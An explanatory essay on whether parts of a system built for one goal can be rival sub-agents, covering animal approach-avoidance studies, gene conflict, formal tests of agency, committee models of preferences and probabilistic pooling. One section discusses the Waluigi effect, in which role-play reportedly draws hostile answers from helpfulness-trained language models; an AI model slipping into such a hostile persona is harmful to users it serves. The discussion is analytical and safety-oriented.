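# Conflicting sub-agents inside a system built for a single goal

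## Why conflict inside a system with one goal is a puzzle

Internal conflict is opposition among the parts of a single system, such as an animal, a person, a firm or a computer program. It is easy to understand when the parts began with different interests, as in a coalition government. It is harder to understand when natural selection, an engineer or a training procedure has shaped the whole system for a single end and some of its parts still oppose one another. Biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have not settled whether such parts can have goals of their own, or where those goals would come from.

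The standard illustration is an experiment by the American psychologist Neal Miller, who trained hungry rats to run down a short alley to food and then gave them an electric shock when they reached it. On later trials, the rats went part of the way and stopped, and the stronger the shock had been, the farther from the food they stopped (Coons, *Neal E. Miller*, 2014). Miller explained this with two tendencies that both grow as the rat nears the food. The tendency to avoid grows more steeply than the tendency to approach, so the two usually become equal somewhere along the alley, and the rat stops there. A hungrier rat stops closer to the food, where the tendency to avoid is stronger, so it is more afraid when it stops.

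Neuroscientists have since traced some of the neural circuits involved. Mice eat less when a predator is nearby, and *Lateral hypothalamic glutamatergic inputs to VTA glutamatergic neurons mediate prioritization of innate defensive behavior over feeding* describes an experiment that used light to silence one pathway between two regions deep in the mouse brain. While the pathway was silenced, the predator no longer reduced feeding. In *Hypothalamic POMC Neurons Gate the Fear‐Feeding Trade‐Off*, Miralpeix, Eraso‐Pichot and colleagues (2026) instead activated a group of neurons in fasted mice during a threat the mice had learned to expect, and feeding fell. According to *A Selective Cortico‐Limbic Network Organizes Behavior During Reward Seeking Under Threat*, reward seeking and defence rely on partly distinct circuits, and the animal has to integrate them into one course of action.

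The push toward food and the push away from danger both serve survival. An animal that never risks danger loses food it needs, and an animal that ignores danger may not live to eat again. But stopping halfway seems odd. The shock came only at the food, so a rat that stops halfway gets nothing to eat and is no safer from the shock than if it had never set out. If the rat instead compared the value of eating and taking the shock with the value of staying away hungry, it could act on whichever was larger. Danger would count against approaching, food would count in favor, and the comparison would give one answer with no conflict left over. Compared with that procedure, having two parts push in opposite directions seems to waste energy and time.

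The same puzzle arises for programs. According to *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, the creatures in artificial life simulations usually have one overall objective, to keep themselves going by avoiding threats and finding resources. Some of these programs estimate how well each possible action serves that objective. Others run several channels in parallel from sensors to motors, and behaviour emerges from the competition among them. If a creature has only one purpose, it is not obvious why anyone would build it with competing channels.

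### Parts, sub-agents and conflicts of interest

A system's *design objective* is the single quantity that its builder, its training or natural selection shaped the whole system to optimize. For an animal, this is fitness, roughly its success in passing on its genes. For a simulated creature, it is whatever score the programmer chose. A *part* is any component that receives inputs and influences what the whole system does. The pathway that curbs feeding near a predator is a part, whether or not it has aims.

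A *utility* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent can have a utility without doing any arithmetic, as long as it chooses as if it were trying to get a high number. A *sub-agent* is a part whose behaviour is well explained by its own utility, including in situations it has not met before. This condition is demanding, so a circuit that does nothing but fire at the smell of a cat may be better described as a switch.

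*Opposition* is a much weaker condition, met whenever two parts push the system's behaviour in contrary directions, for whatever reason. Miller's two tendencies are in opposition, but his graph does not show that the rat contains two sub-agents, because approach and avoidance could just as well be two terms in one sum. A *conflict of interest* requires two sub-agents whose utilities are such that no joint action open to them is best for both.

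Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren (2019), in *Empathic Autonomous Agents*, put this last idea formally, for software agents that act at the same moment. Each agent has a finite list of possible actions, and its utility *u* depends on what all the agents do. Write argmax *u*₁ for the set of action combinations that give agent 1 its highest utility, and likewise for the others. The agents have a conflict of interest when these sets share no member:

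argmax *u*₁ ∩ argmax *u*₂ ∩ … ∩ argmax *u*ₙ = ∅

(The formula printed in the paper has "≠" where the authors' own definition in words requires "=".)

In their example, two vehicles, A and B, arrive at a bottleneck that only one can enter at a time. A takes 20 units of time to get through and B takes 10, so B waits longer if it goes second than A does. Each cell below gives A's utility and then B's.

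| | B drives | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A drives | −∞, −∞ (crash) | 1, 0.8 |
| A waits | 0.9, 1 | 0, 0 (both wait forever) |

Each vehicle does best when it drives and the other waits. No cell is best for both A and B, so they have a conflict of interest.

The conflict is mild. Both vehicles rank the crash last, both do far better if either one goes first than if neither moves, and giving way lowers A's payoff by only 0.1 and B's by only 0.2. Kampik and colleagues concede that the bare definition covers many situations that most societies would not count as conflicts, and they add a test of which outcomes each agent would find acceptable. Whether a situation meets the definition also depends on what the agents can do. If a second lane let both vehicles drive at once without crashing, the top left cell would become 1, 1 and the conflict would disappear, even though waiting would still lower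 each vehicle's payoff by as much as before. An animal's body imposes a limit like the single lane's, since it cannot move toward the food and away from it at the same time.

### Haig's fitness maximizing computer

The evolutionary biologist David Haig came to the puzzle through the experience of making hard decisions. *Intrapersonal conflict* (Haig, 2006) begins with the psychologist William James, who distinguished five types of decision, only one of which takes effort. In that type, the chooser keeps both options in view to the end and feels the loss of the one given up, which James compared to driving a thorn into one's own flesh. Haig contrasted this with an imaginary "fitness maximizing computer", which would have no reason to agonise because it would simply choose the alternative with the highest expected utility, meaning the average utility of its possible results weighted by their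 probabilities. In a 2002 talk, *Genomic Imprinting*, Haig had pointed out that a difficult decision can use up a person's energies for a day even when choosing either option at once would have been better.

In *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?*, the philosopher David Spurrett (2016) distinguishes two claims behind the imaginary computer. The first, about behaviour, is that natural selection should produce animals whose choices consistently track fitness. Behavioural ecologists work with something like this when they look for a "common currency" for comparing the costs and benefits of feeding, fleeing and mating. The second, about mechanism, is that the animal makes its choices by computing values on a single internal scale. Some neuroscientists have argued that orderly trade-offs between different kinds of reward are impossible without such a scale.

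Either of the two claims can be true without the other. Many behavioural ecologists take no position on mechanism, and others assume that numerous semi-independent control systems produce good behaviour without any central calculation. Spurrett also allows that conflicting sub-agents might together produce perfectly consistent behaviour. An observer cannot infer internal harmony from consistently sensible choices, or rival sub-agents from vacillation.

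Haig proposed three explanations of inner conflict, which might each apply to different cases or even work together. One is that some of the conflict is only apparent. Haig asked whether the feeling of effort might just reflect how hard a problem is to compute. If so, a person who feels torn is working through a long calculation. The halting rat can be explained similarly. Animals regularly hesitate and assess risk when food and threat coincide, and an animal that pauses may be collecting information for one decision, without any internal conflict.

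Haig's next explanation is that adaptation has limits. Selection has to trade one design goal against another, and past some point, improving decision-making further loses more on other goals than it gains. *Evolution of utilities* (2011), in the journal *Theoretical Economics*, also looks to design constraints to explain why evolution would build an agent to do anything other than maximise fitness. One constraint is that pleasures and pains can only be so large or so small. This constraint alone is harmless, because better alternatives need only get higher utilities than worse ones, and any range, however narrow, has room for that. So an explanation of this type has to name a particular limit and show how it leads to parts that oppose each other.

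The remaining possibility is that the conflict is real, and that different agents contributing to mental activity have different ultimate ends. Haig's main candidates for the source of this conflict are genes. A gene from an animal's mother can sometimes benefit from behaviour that doesn't benefit a gene from its father, because some of the animal's relatives are related to it through only one parent. This explanation gives up the assumption of a single goal, since selection is then acting on the genes separately. It also fits the rat in the alley poorly. The rat would need one set of genes for approaching food and another for avoiding shocks, and the two sets would have to benefit unequally from meals and from safety. There is no evident reason why they would.

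Biologists who start from the genes tend to think that harmony, rather than conflict, needs explaining. In *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*, Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023) discuss what they call the paradox of the organism, which is that organisms behave as coherent, purposeful wholes even though cancer cells and selfish genetic elements could undermine them from within. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Paradox of the Organism*, a volume that Ågren and Patten edited, one contributor argues, however, that talk of conflict between the levels of an organism is a metaphor.

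### Specified or emergent, simulated or true

Haig's list mixes where a conflict came from with whether its sides have anything at stake, though the two vary independently. A conflict is *specified* when the task, the rewards or the selection process gives the parts opposed interests from the start. It is *emergent* when it arises between parts that selection or training shaped only for their effect on one design objective. In a *simulated* conflict, a single process represents opposing sides that have no stake or power of their own. In a *true* conflict, the sides are sub-agents whose interests conflict. Spurrett would add that they need some means of expressing that conflict.

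| | Simulated | True |
|---|---|---|
| Specified | A playwright accepts a commission for a scene with a quarrel and writes both roles | Two mouse genes, one active when it comes from the father and the other when it comes from the mother, push growth in opposite directions |
| Emergent | A reasoner whose only reward is for correct answers falls into the habit of raising objections and replying to them | Parts of a decision-making system, shaped only for the performance of the whole, come to have opposed utilities |

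The playwright wants only a good scene, and neither character is worse off for losing the quarrel. The reasoner's case is emergent because nobody asked for objections, but no part of the reasoner is worse off when an objection fails.

The mouse genes Spurrett describes are Igf2 and Igf2r. The active copy of Igf2 comes from the father and produces a growth factor. The active copy of Igf2r comes from the mother and produces a protein that binds the growth factor and breaks it down. When Igf2 is inactive the mouse is smaller than normal, and when both copies of Igf2 are active it is larger. When both genes work as usual their effects largely cancel, which uses energy for little benefit. According to the kinship theory, this opposition arises because the mother's future litters may have other fathers, so genes from the present father are harmed less if this fetus takes more than its share. The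 opposition therefore existed in the selection pressures on the genes before any mouse grew. Genes have no aims in the ordinary sense, so the case counts as true conflict only if it is enough to assign them a utility that merely fits their effects.

The cell for conflict that is both emergent and true is hard to fill, because nothing in the system's history gave its parts a reason to conflict. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) claimed that, under natural physiological limits, the best possible decision-making system for a single purpose can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another. If they are right, two of Haig's explanations belong together, because the limits on a brain can themselves cause real conflict inside it.

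## When a part of a system counts as an agent with its own utility

Livnat and Pippenger's claim depends on what it takes for a part of a brain to have its own utility. Everything has one if the standard is loose enough, because for any record of what a part did, one can define a utility that gives 1 to exactly those actions and 0 to all others. The part then maximises that utility. This standard would give a utility to a falling stone. It would also make two meshed gears conflicting agents, because they turn in opposite directions and would therefore have opposed utilities.

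A utility function that fits a part's behaviour is an *as-if utility*, whether or not anything in the part represents it. Writing down the trivial as-if utility requires already knowing what the part does. The function is as long as the record of behaviour it came from, and it doesn't help predict what the part will do in situations outside that record. Computer scientists have proposed several stricter standards, most of which build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that an observer may treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

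### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two ways of predicting a system. A device description states how the system responds to each input. An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best available action toward it. Starting from even odds, they used Bayes' rule to compute the probability that the system is an agent:

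P(agent) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

Here *G* is the probability that agent descriptions give to the observed behaviour, averaged over all the goals considered, and *D* is the corresponding average over device descriptions. Averaging penalises complexity because there are enormously many possible tables of responses. Each table therefore gets little weight, and has to fit the behaviour much better than a goal does to make up for that. A thermostat falls near the border between agent and device, because "heat when the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. A neural network that plays Go is easier to describe as an agent, even if it only reacts to each position without looking ahead, because "it tries to win" is much shorter than a list of its internal weights.

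In the experiments, a triangle moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The balloons were the only goals considered. Each device description was a fixed rule that set the triangle's next move based on its previous move and whatever lay in front of it. There are about 10¹⁴ such rules. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of *D* and of *G*, so a lower number means a better prediction.

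| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 92.1 with a fixed goal, 30.3 if the goal can switch |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the difference gives odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The clumsy route also counts as the work of an agent, because that balloon was hard to reach at all.

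These verdicts depend on which goals the experimenters listed. A person might say that the triangle that turns at walls wants to avoid them, but that goal was not listed, so it could not raise *G*. The path that changes direction looks like a device's if the goal has to stay fixed, but like an agent's if the goal can switch. Someone could equally describe it as the path of two sub-agents taking turns steering, and the path alone would not be enough to choose between these descriptions. Orseau and colleagues accept that an observer can describe any physical system as an agent or as a device. Their probability measures how much sense each description makes to an observer with particular background knowledge.

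Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, objected that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the ideal size for blocking a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. They proposed that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently.

In the paper's example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and lets the mouse learn this, a mouse that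 wants cheese will switch to going left. It will also switch if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side. To find out whether the mouse values its position for its own sake, the experimenter can make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it valued its position only as a means of getting cheese.

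Many parts fail the test alone but pass it when considered together with the process that designed them. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on in the cold, so the thermostat fails. But its designers would have built a different thermostat for such a heater, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues likewise hold that a program that has stopped learning is generally not an agent alone, but is one together with its training. Natural selection might reshape a fixed circuit in an animal if the circuit's effects changed, but only in whatever direction raised fitness. That adaptation would be evidence of the design objective and would not show that the circuit has a separate utility. A part that keeps learning during the animal's life is a better candidate for an agent with its own utility, because it may learn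 to bring about something narrower than fitness.

The number of agents also depends on how detailed the model of the system is. Many programs that learn from reward contain an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues model the actor as maximising *Y*, the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic maximises −(*R* − *Y*)², where *R* is the actual reward, so it does best when its prediction is exactly right. Their procedure finds two agents with different utilities. A coarser model of the same program, with fewer variables, is also accurate but has only one agent. The actor's utility would be highest if the critic overstated every reward, though the actor cannot make it do so. The different utilities come from the designers, who gave each part a *local objective*, a target that differs from the design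 objective.

### A score for goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives only a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also pointed out that its answer for one and the same mouse can depend on how the modeller labels the variables. They proposed a score instead. For a candidate utility *U*, they predict that the system will choose action *d* with probability

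π_β(*d*) ∝ exp(β · E[*U* | *d*])

where β stands for competence. At β = 0 the predicted choice is random, and as β grows it approaches the best action every time. For one choice among *n* actions, the score is

max over β of E[ln π_β(*d*)] − ln(1/*n*)

which is how much better this rule predicts the actual choices, at the most favourable β, than a blind guess does. Take a mouse that can tell which of two sides the cheese is on and goes to it 80% of the time. The best β makes the rule predict exactly 80%, and the average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A blind guess gets ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse scores 0.19, against 0.69 for a mouse that never misses.

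The score avoids the triviality problem by limiting what the utility can refer to. If it could refer to the part's own actions, every part that behaves predictably would get the maximum score, even a gear. MacDermott and colleagues therefore score a system on the results of its actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and not on the actions themselves. For the same reason, they say, it would not be very insightful to score a language model on the text it outputs. A part also scores zero for anything it cannot influence. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use a test that does not rule out parts without influence. They ask whether an observer can consistently read a machine's internal states as beliefs about a decision problem. A machine with no outputs can pass this test, with "actions" that exist only in the interpretation.

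MacDermott and colleagues' experiments show that the utility that best predicts a system's behaviour can be narrower than the one that produced it. In their grid, a program had to reach a goal while wind sometimes pushed it toward a cliff. As they widened the goal from one square to four, the score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easy goal is weak evidence of aiming for it. The score for the best-fitting utility they could find stayed between 32 and 36. The program always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did.

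They also proved a theorem that suggests how a part of a single-purpose system could come to seem to have a purpose of its own. If a part is connected to a distant result only through an intermediate quantity, it scores at least as high on goal-directedness toward that quantity as toward the result. For example, a circuit that affected an animal's survival only through how much the animal ate would look at least as goal-directed toward eating as toward surviving. The condition is strict enough that it would fail if the circuit also responded to the animal's fat reserves, because reserves affect survival by other routes as well.

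A part that drives an animal toward food and a part that drives it away could get the same score for the same utility. For example, a mouse that always runs away from cheese scores 0.69 for the utility "get cheese", because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative whenever the behaviour does worse than chance. The score also covers only the situations where it was measured, and a utility that happens to correlate with the real goal can do well until the situation changes. To count as a sub-agent, a part must also behave as the utility predicts in new situations, and testing this requires interventions like the ones Kenton and colleagues describe.

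### One chooser described as a committee

All of these tests need someone to pick out the part first. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, instead reasoned from the behaviour of a whole system to the sub-agents that might be inside it. He started with incomplete preferences, in which the chooser does not rank some pairs of options. For example, a person might prefer any topping to plain cheese pizza, and prefer pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. When offered a swap between pepperoni and mushroom, this person always keeps what they have.

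Wentworth showed that a committee of two would behave the same way if it switched pizzas only when the switch lowered neither member's utility. In committee A below, one member likes pepperoni, the other likes mushrooms, and neither minds the other's topping.

| | A: pepperoni member | A: mushroom member | B: first member | B: second member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
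| Mushroom | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Any set of preferences over finitely many options has a committee like this, as long as the preferences do not run in a circle. The number of members in the smallest such committee is the preferences' *order dimension*, which is two for the pizzas. One member would not be enough, because that member would rank pepperoni and mushroom on a single scale. The chooser would then swap the lower-ranked pizza for the higher, or be willing to swap in either direction if they ranked equally. Wentworth applied the same idea to financial markets, where traders accept only deals that leave them no worse off, and guessed that human behaviour is close to a committee's in most situations.

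Committee A is not the only committee that fits these choices, though. Committee B accepts and refuses exactly the same swaps, but both of its members like both toppings and disagree only about which is better. Adding a third member who counts toppings wouldn't change the choices, since that member would never object to a swap the others accept. The single rule "switch only if you lose no topping" fits as well. The vetoes also don't prove that the members' interests conflict. In both committees, the pizza with both toppings is best for everyone, so their interests conflict only when that pizza is unavailable.

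To find out which committee is real, if either is, someone would have to look inside the system or interfere with it. If an experimenter could disable the member that favours pepperoni, the remaining member of committee A would trade a pepperoni pizza for plain cheese, since it loses nothing by the swap. The remaining member of committee B would refuse. Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, gives a similar example with a small neural network that must output yes when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Two intermediate units feed an output unit, which can turn on either when both intermediate units are on or when at least one is. The intermediate units do different jobs in the two versions. Both versions produce the right output in all four training cases, but their outputs differ for half of the other possible inputs.

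Incomplete preferences may not involve several agents. Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, attributes some of them to a person who considers several utility functions reasonable and cannot decide between options that those functions rank differently. The functions are then candidates for one person's judgement, rather than separate agents with the power to veto.

Wentworth later withdrew part of his argument. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell argued that sub-agents with real interests would do better by making contracts. Their example is two friends sharing a pizza.

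| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck on mushroom or anchovy even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Both can benefit if each agrees to give up his veto some of the time. If the agreement moves 10% of the probability from mushroom to anchovy and another 10% from anchovy to pepperoni, David gains 0.2 utility from the first shift and loses 0.1 from the second, while John loses 0.1 and then gains 0.2, so each is 0.1 better off on average. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such contracts remain worth making until the pair behaves like one agent with one utility.

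If *Why Not Subagents?* is right, real sub-agents that can make binding agreements should not leave the whole system with incomplete preferences for long. Preferences that stay incomplete suggest either that there are no sub-agents or that they cannot bind themselves. But the argument is informal, and the paper admits that it treats the sub-agents as short-sighted when they trade and far-sighted when they sign contracts. A commenter replied that the argument covers only one decision rule, which rejects any option that any of the agent's utilities ranks below the current one, and that an agent with incomplete preferences could follow a different rule.

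### Sub-agents as probability distributions

A committee of this kind deals only in certain outcomes. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, developed a theory for systems that produce outcomes with probabilities, as a language model does when it picks the next word. Each sub-agent *i* is a probability distribution *P*ᵢ over the possible outcomes, and its utility for an outcome *o* is ln *P*ᵢ(*o*), so it values most what it considers most likely. The whole combines its sub-agents by *logarithmic pooling*:

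*P*(*o*) = (1/*Z*) · *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ · *P*₂(*o*)^β₂ · … · *P*ₙ(*o*)^βₙ

The weights β sum to 1, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula is equivalent to adding up the sub-agents' weighted utilities and turning the total back into probabilities. Because it multiplies the sub-agents' weighted probabilities, an outcome to which one sub-agent assigns a near-zero probability becomes very unlikely for the whole system.

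Lee and colleagues ask whether a sub-agent does better under the pool than it would if outcomes followed its own distribution. The difference is its *welfare gap*:

Δᵢ = E_P[ln *P*ᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[ln *P*ᵢ] = H(*P*ᵢ) − H(*P*) − KL(*P*‖*P*ᵢ)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. A sub-agent gains when the pool is more concentrated than its own distribution but still resembles it.

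With only two possible outcomes, two different sub-agents can never both gain. For example, if their distributions are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6) with equal weights, the square roots of the products are √0.32 ≈ 0.566 and √0.12 ≈ 0.346, and dividing by their sum gives a pool of about (0.62, 0.38). The first sub-agent has a gap of about −0.25 and the second of about −0.09, so both lose. A sub-agent gains only if its favourite outcome is more likely in the pool than in its own distribution, and the pool always lies between the two distributions. Even if both favour the same outcome, the one that favours it more strongly loses.

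With three or more outcomes, every sub-agent can gain. Suppose the two sub-agents are (0.6, 0.3999, 0.0001) and (0.6, 0.0001, 0.3999), again with equal weights. Each nearly rules out the other's second choice, so the pool is about (0.979, 0.010, 0.010). Their shared favourite happens almost every time, and each sub-agent gains about 0.07. Unlike the pair in the two-outcome example, these two have no conflict of interest, because the same outcome is best for both.

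Averaging the probabilities directly, called *linear pooling*, cannot make some sub-agents better off without making any worse off. It is like letting one sub-agent, chosen at random, decide alone. The same pair with three outcomes would pool to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and each would lose about 1.66, mostly because an outcome it considered almost impossible would happen a fifth of the time. In general, the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies, and the divergences are never negative, so the weighted average of the welfare gaps cannot be above zero.

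These theorems show which sub-agents could combine well, but not whether a given system has any. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of different components. A fair coin is the equal-weight pool of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), or of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), but no one would conclude that it contains one agent that prefers heads and another that prefers tails. One can even choose some of the components arbitrarily and then find others that bring the pool back to the original distribution. Requiring every component to gain rules out splitting the coin, but it doesn't make the answer unique in general. The pool of (0.7, 0.29982, 0.00018) and (0.7, 0.00018, 0.29982) matches the three-outcome pool above to three decimal places, and each component gains about 0.16. A sub-agent can also gain from joining a pool while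 one of its own sub-agents loses.

The theory also treats a prediction as a preference, but someone who gives rain an 80% chance may not want it to rain. Lee and colleagues draw on *active inference*, a theory in which agents predict the outcomes they aim for and act to make those predictions come true. They add that developers train language models to maximise log probability. But that training changes the model's probabilities to fit a fixed text, whereas the welfare gap holds a sub-agent's probabilities fixed and measures how well it would do if the outcomes changed.

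The objection is weaker for a language model writing text, because the model writes each word with the probability it assigns to that word. But ln *P*ᵢ is still a strange utility. A sub-agent with the distribution (0.8, 0.2) that maximised this utility would choose the first outcome every time and get an average utility of −0.22. In the theory, it chooses the second outcome a fifth of the time and averages −0.50. Taking the logarithm also gives every such distribution a utility over its own outputs, which brings back the triviality problem.

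### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues use the theory to explain the Waluigi effect, a reported effect in which training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to get hostile answers out of it, for instance through role-play. The name comes from the villainous counterpart of the video-game character Luigi. In the theory, the benevolent persona, Luigi, is one component of the pool, and a component is opposed to Luigi if it tends to make unlikely what Luigi makes likely. Suppose training changes the model's overall output only slightly but raises Luigi's weight by more than that change alone would allow. By the theorem, opposed components must then gain weight, unless components on Luigi's side lose enough weight to compensate.

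For example, suppose a model can give a kind answer or a hostile one, and its components assign these answers probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) for Luigi, (0.2, 0.8) for Waluigi and (0.5, 0.5) for a neutral component. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the model gives each answer half the time. Moving 0.1 of weight from the neutral component to Luigi raises the share of kind answers to about 53%. To keep it at 50%, Waluigi's weight must also rise to 0.3.

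The result assumes that the components exist, that training changes only their weights, and that the model's output barely changes. The last assumption is strange for training meant to make a model kinder, since the developers want a move from 50% to 53%. Lee and colleagues also consider a case with one Waluigi in which no neutral or friendly component loses weight, and they conclude that Waluigi's weight must rise if the output changes little enough. Those conditions cannot all hold. The weights sum to 1, so if Luigi's rises and no neutral or friendly component's falls, Waluigi's must fall. The general theorem is unaffected, because a neutral component can lose weight, as in the example. But in the example the model behaves exactly as it did before, so Waluigi's extra weight has no visible effect. Explaining why hostile answers become easier to elicit would also require an account of how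 prompts act on the components.

Lee and colleagues use the same framework to recommend bringing Waluigi out and then suppressing it. They prove that, to a first approximation, this reduces the probability of bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone does, for a given small change to the model. They note that the two names are heuristic labels for components of a probability model, which need not match any circuit or persona inside a real network. The mathematics would be the same for a model with two rival circuits and for a single process that can write in either voice.

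## Opposition between parts that is not a conflict of interest

Two parts can push a system in opposite directions even if neither has a utility function of its own, or if both have the same one. Many pairs of parts in the body oppose each other without having any goals.

### Opponent processes

Animals typically sense temperatures above some threshold with one kind of receptor and temperatures below it with another. Signals from the warm receptors lead the body to cool itself, and those from the cold receptors lead it to warm itself. The animal has a single interest in staying within a certain range, which it can leave in either direction. Spurrett calls it muddled to see two interests here, one in being too cold and one in being too hot.

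Spurrett offers two reasons why selection might have produced a pair of receptors rather than one thermometer. The two receptors may have evolved separately. Or the pair may be a workaround for the fact that a nerve cell signals by its firing rate, which cannot go below zero. Suppose the warm receptor's rate stands for degrees above the threshold and the cold receptor's rate for degrees below it. At two degrees too warm the rates are 2 and 0, and at two degrees too cold they are 0 and 2. Subtracting the cold rate from the warm rate gives 2 and −2, so the pair can represent a quantity that neither receptor could represent alone.

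An observer could still assign each response an as-if utility, but the utilities that fit would not be opposed. For example, if the body cools itself only above 38 °C and warms itself only below 36 °C, the utility for cooling is highest at all temperatures up to 38 °C, and the utility for warming is highest at all temperatures from 36 °C up. Both are therefore at their highest anywhere between 36 and 38 °C.

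An air conditioner set to 20 °C and a heater set to 23 °C in the same office will run against each other all day because their settings are badly chosen, but they do not have a conflict of interest. Although they satisfy the formula for one, since no temperature maximizes both of their as-if utilities, the definition applies only to sub-agents. Neither machine is a sub-agent, because neither would look for another way to reach its temperature if the other machine prevented it.

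The elbow also needs an opposed pair, because a muscle can pull but cannot push. The biceps bends the arm and the triceps straightens it, and people often tense both at once, for example to hold a full cup steady on a moving train. If the biceps exerts a torque of 12 newton metres and the triceps exerts 10 in the other direction, the net torque is 2, but the joint is stiffer than it would be under a single torque of 2, so a jolt moves the cup less. Most of the torque cancels out, much as the effects of Igf2 and Igf2r do in a growing mouse. Unlike the two genes, however, the biceps and triceps do not benefit from different outcomes, so cancelled effort alone is not evidence of conflict.

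### One payoff and separate information

Parts that do have utilities can oppose each other because they have different information. Suppose a system has to say whether an object is on the left or the right, and both are equally likely beforehand. The system has two sensors, and each gets a payoff of 1 if the system names the correct side and 0 otherwise. One sensor, which is correct 90% of the time, reports left, and the other, which is correct 60% of the time, reports right.

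If the sensors' errors are independent, this pair of reports has probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 when the object is on the left and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 when it is on the right. So

P(left | both reports) = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06) ≈ 0.86

The weaker sensor's evidence alone favours right. Once the system has both reports, the sensors no longer disagree, because naming left gives each of them the higher expected payoff.

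Economists call a group like this a team. Marschak (1955) introduced the team in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* as a particularly simple form of organisation. He and Roy Radner later developed the theory in a book. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information. Ui (2008) points out in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* that members of real organisations usually differ in their goals as well. Team theory omits this difference to keep the mathematics manageable.

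A team can still fail badly if its members cannot communicate. Suppose each sensor now controls its own motor, neither sensor receives the other's report, and the payoff is 1 only if both motors turn to the true side. If each motor follows its own sensor, both turn the right way with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and they turn in opposite directions 42% of the time. If the weaker sensor could receive the better one's report, both motors could follow that report and succeed 90% of the time.

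The sensors could also end up with a worse arrangement in which both motors always turn left. This succeeds half the time, and neither sensor can improve on it alone. A motor that began to follow its sensor would sometimes turn right, which never helps while the other motor keeps turning left. Radner called such an arrangement "person-by-person maximal", and Ui notes that game theorists call it an equilibrium. Both sensors would do better if they switched together to following their own observations, so poor coordination keeps them stuck.

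Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, states that standard team problems contain no conflict of interest, and contrasts them with a firm whose managers each maximise their own division's profit. The head of the firm bases decisions on the managers' reports, so a manager may gain by sending false information. If each manager instead gets a fixed share of the whole firm's profit, they all benefit from accurate reports. Extra information always helps a team that makes the best use of it, but Ui cites several models in which it does harm because the players have different goals.

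However, behaviour alone may not show whether two parts form a team. Ui studies *potential games*, in which players with different payoffs have the same equilibria as a team with one suitably chosen payoff. In a simple version of Ui's model of a firm, two workers split the value they produce equally. Effort by either worker adds 3 to the value and costs that worker 2. Each gets back only 1.5 of the 3 they add, so neither works and both get 0, although each would get 1 if both worked.

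In a team, both members could share a payoff equal to half of the value produced minus both their costs. Effort by either member changes this payoff by 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so neither works, just like the workers in the firm. But only the workers in the firm have a conflict of interest, since each would do best if only the other worked.

### Habit and planning

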